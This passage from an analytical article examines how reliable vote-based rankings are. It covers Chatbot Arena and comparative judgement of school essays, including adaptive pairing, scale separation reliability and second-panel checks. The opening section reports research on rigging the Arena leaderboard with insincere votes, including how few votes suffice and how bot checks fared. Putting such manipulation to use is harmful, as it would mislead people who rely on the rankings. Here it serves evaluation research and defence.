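Votes cast to promote a particular system are a more serious problem, because they all push in the same direction. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, all three systems rose at least four places when 10% of the votes were insincere votes in their favour. Other studies found that a much smaller share of votes could change a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with Chatbot Arena's developers, found that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking in an offline copy of the site. Huang and colleagues cite work by Rui Min and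 others in which a few hundred votes, added to about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks.

Confidence intervals do not protect a ranking against insincere votes. Their calculation counts these votes as ordinary evidence, so a successful campaign would move a system's score and make its interval slightly narrower.

Besides filtering repeated prompts and anomalous voters, Arena checks for bots and limits votes from each network address. Singh and colleagues, who criticise the site on other grounds, credit it with substantial efforts to keep the votes reliable. Zhao and colleagues point out that these measures are better at stopping bots than at identifying careless people, and they found the bot checks of October 2024 inadequate. The researchers who later collaborated with the developers added further defences and concluded that these made manipulation substantially more costly.

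Arena's evaluation policy of April 2026 doesn't describe its checks for insincere votes. Outsiders can't test how many insincere votes remain in the current ranking because Arena hasn't published most of the votes.

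## What repeated judging panels in education show about reliability

The most direct way to check a ranking is to have different people judge the same work and see whether they produce the same order. Education researchers have done this with pupils' essays and exam scripts, which they rank with the same Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses for chatbots. In one check, the usual reliability statistic implied that a second panel would reproduce the ranking almost exactly, but the two panels agreed only moderately.

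### How schools use comparative judgement

Examiners normally mark essays against written criteria. In the 1990s Alastair Pollitt, then a research director at Cambridge Assessment, which runs several exam boards, began asking judges to choose the better of two pieces of work instead. This method, known as comparative judgement, was meant to let strict and lenient judges still agree. Commercial services now use it to assess children's writing at scale in England, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters* (2022).

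Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the first full trial of Pollitt's adaptive version. In 2009, 28 judges, most of them teachers, compared 357 portfolios of pupils' design work. They made 3,416 comparisons, which covered less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software chose the pairs in rounds:

1. In the first round, it paired the portfolios at random.
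2. In the next three rounds, it paired portfolios that had the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. From then on, it estimated scores after each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 log-odds apart, so that the better portfolio would win two times in three.

A pair at that distance gives about 90% as much information as an evenly matched pair and is easier to judge. Arena also uses earlier votes to choose pairs, but it follows a different rule.

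### Scale separation reliability

Education researchers usually report the precision of such a ranking as its scale separation reliability, the share of the variance in the estimated scores that is not estimation error:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the coefficient was about (9 − 0.45)/9 = 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

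If the model is correct and a second panel is as precise as the first, the coefficient should equal the correlation between the two panels' scores, because those scores differ only in their errors. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.95 means that the panels would put two randomly chosen essays in the same order 90% of the time.

The coefficient describes the whole scale, so it can be high even when neighbouring items can't be told apart. For the top six systems in Arena's mid-November 2026 table, the formula gives nearly 0.9, although the votes aren't enough to establish which of the top two is better. The figure for all 427 systems would probably be even higher, because the weaker systems increase the spread of the scores.

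### How adaptive pairing inflates the coefficient

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment suspected that the very high coefficients came partly from the way the software chose pairs. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated random judgements, which contain no information about quality, and still obtained coefficients above 0.8.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that many essays are equally good and the judges toss a coin for each decision. Every essay first has eight comparisons with random opponents, then eight more. The table gives approximate results in log-odds:

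| Stage | Standard deviation of scores | Standard error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| After eight random comparisons | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| After eight more random comparisons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After eight more against essays with equally many wins | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Early luck averages out when opponents are random, but adaptive pairing matches an essay that won six of its first eight comparisons with others that also won six. On average these essays win half of their later comparisons, as the model predicts for equally strong essays, so their scores stay high as a group. The later comparisons never test whether the lucky essays are better than the rest, but the formula for the standard error counts them in full. The calculated error therefore shrinks while the spread caused by luck remains.

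Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that a given set of results produces the same fitted scores however the software chose the pairs. Adaptive pairing distorts scores by making results that lead to extreme scores more likely. For example, when two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent can push that essay's score very high.

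Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations were unrealistic, so Bramley and a colleague tested the effect on real work. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, presented early results, and the final version appeared in 2019. Examiners judged 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16:

| Exercise | Essays | Judges | Judgements per essay | Coefficient |
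|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs | 150 | 18 | 14.4 | 0.97 |
| Random pairs, with new judges | 150 | 16 | 13.3 | 0.72 |
| Almost every pair in a subset | 20 | 17 | 17 | – |

The third exercise, with judges from the first, showed how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. Correcting for this lowered the adaptive coefficient from 0.97 to 0.84, so error made up 16% of the variance instead of 3%. That is still higher than the 0.72 from random pairs. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the Principal Examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays by the same pupils, so the adaptive ranking was no more valid than the random one.

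Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data and found that the scores themselves were stretched. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.65 in the adaptive exercise, 1.77 with random pairs and 1.52 when all the judgements were combined. An essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale, but 82% of the time on the combined scale.

A penalty that pulls scores towards the average can reduce the stretching, but the result depends heavily on the penalty. The penalty that appears most common in education left the adaptive standard deviation at 3.76, while another brought it down to 1.91. Hamilton and Tawn preferred a bootstrap correction, but they couldn't apply it to these essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable.

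### What second panels found

Kimbell reports three checks in which two panels judged the same work using the adaptive software. In two studies of mathematics, the correlations between the panels were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reliability coefficients of about 0.9. The third check used theory of knowledge essays from the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. Its reliability coefficient was 0.95, but the correlation between the panels was only 0.64. With a correlation of 0.64, two panels would agree on the order of two randomly chosen essays about 72% of the time, compared with 90% for a correlation of 0.95.

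Adaptive pairing alone doesn't explain why the essays did so much worse than the mathematics, since all three checks used the same algorithm. Judges probably disagree more about what makes a good philosophical essay than about what makes good mathematics. Such disagreement can also add to the problems with adaptive pairing, which inflated the coefficient in simulations by the software's developers when judges were inconsistent, especially in the early rounds.

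The developers' solution was to keep paired items at least 1.5 log-odds apart, so that the better one would win about 82% of the time, and to wait 15 rounds before trusting the coefficient. Bramley told Kimbell that this seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. No More Marking, which runs the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

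The coefficient can also be a poor guide to agreement between panels even when the pairing is not adaptive. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) studied five assessments that were repeated with separate groups of judges. Allowing for sampling error, they estimated that the coefficient could be as much as 0.15 below the true correlation between groups or 0.3 above it. They considered this good agreement, but a coefficient of 0.85 could then go with a correlation of only 0.55.

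Some of this gap arose because the groups differed in expertise. In one assessment, seven recruitment consultants ranked 42 CVs with a coefficient of 0.88, while two groups of about 50 psychology students ranked the same CVs with coefficients of 0.62 and 0.66. The consultants' ranking also had more comparisons per CV (22 against 15), but not enough to explain the difference.

Few researchers have the resources for a second panel, so many split their judges at random into two halves, fit scores to each half and correlate them. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, did this for 101 sets of judgements, mostly from education. The median reliability coefficient was 0.91, and the median correlation between halves was 0.79. Halving the data would by itself lower a reliability of 0.91 to about 0.83. Adaptive pairing and lasting disagreements between judges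 could explain the rest of the gap.

The gap was sometimes much larger. In an unpublished study with nine novice judges, the coefficient was 0.76 but the halves correlated at 0.26. In its guidance, *Reliability*, No More Marking calls the coefficient contentious and "arguably opaque", and advises researchers to also report the correlation between two groups of judges.

### How many judgements each item needs

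Kinnear and colleagues cite an analysis by Verhavert and others of 49 assessments, which found that each script needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability coefficient of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Based on their own, more varied collection, they recommend at least 20 comparisons per item and a coefficient of at least 0.8. In 32 of the 35 cases where half of a panel reached 0.8, its scores correlated above 0.7 with the other half's.

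Three studies in which members of the public tasted coffee, ice cream and pizza did not fit this pattern. Each product had more than 100 comparisons, but the coefficients were below 0.8. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that people like different foods. Opposing tastes bring the pooled scores closer together, so even small errors make up a large share of the variance. The products may also have been almost equally good, which would have the same effect.

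### What carries over to chatbot votes

Adaptive pairing should stretch Arena's scale much less than it stretched the essay scale, because most systems have thousands of votes. After 4,000 decisive votes against closely matched opponents, luck moves a score by about 5 Elo points, versus more than 100 after eight. Five points is negligible across the whole list but can still matter for a new system near the top. In simulations, Sargent and colleagues showed that even with many votes, adaptive pairing can make the intervals for close pairs miss the true gap too often.

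Exam research also suggests that the number of judgements matters more than the comparison format. In an experiment described by Cambridge University Press & Assessment, Tom Benton and Tom Gallacher converted several examiners' marks into artificial comparisons and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. The resulting scores were as good at predicting pupils' other results as scores from real comparisons. This finding may not hold for chatbots, because examiners, unlike Arena's visitors, learn a common marking standard.

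Agreement between exam panels depends partly on who the judges are. Whitehouse and Pollitt concluded that judges need to be teaching at the level they assess. Exam researchers also know which judge made each decision, so they can remove careless judges. In the GCSE study, they excluded a judge who averaged one second per decision and often disagreed with the others. Few of Arena's voters vote often enough to be screened this way, and they have no shared purpose. One visitor may want working code and another an entertaining story, so their disagreements may be more like the public's disagreements about food than examiners' disagreements about essays.

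A second exam panel reads the same essays as the first, whereas a second group of Arena visitors would type different prompts and receive different answers. A change in the ranking could therefore come from the people, the prompts or the answers. To isolate the effect of the people, a leaderboard's operators would have to save the prompts and answers and show them to a new panel.

Some AI leaderboards have published partial versions of this check. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge individual battles but didn't produce a second ranking. *Ideation Arena* compared the rankings from random halves of its raters with the full ranking instead of with each other.

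Arena could test its published margins without recruiting anyone by randomly splitting its voter identifiers into two groups and fitting scores to each. If the margins are right, the two scores for a system with a margin of ±10 points should differ by about 10 points (one standard deviation). If the differences across the list were consistently larger than the margins imply, the margins would be too narrow, perhaps because some people vote repeatedly for the same systems. Both groups would come from the same pool of visitors, so testing whether the ranking holds for a different public would still require a panel recruited elsewhere.
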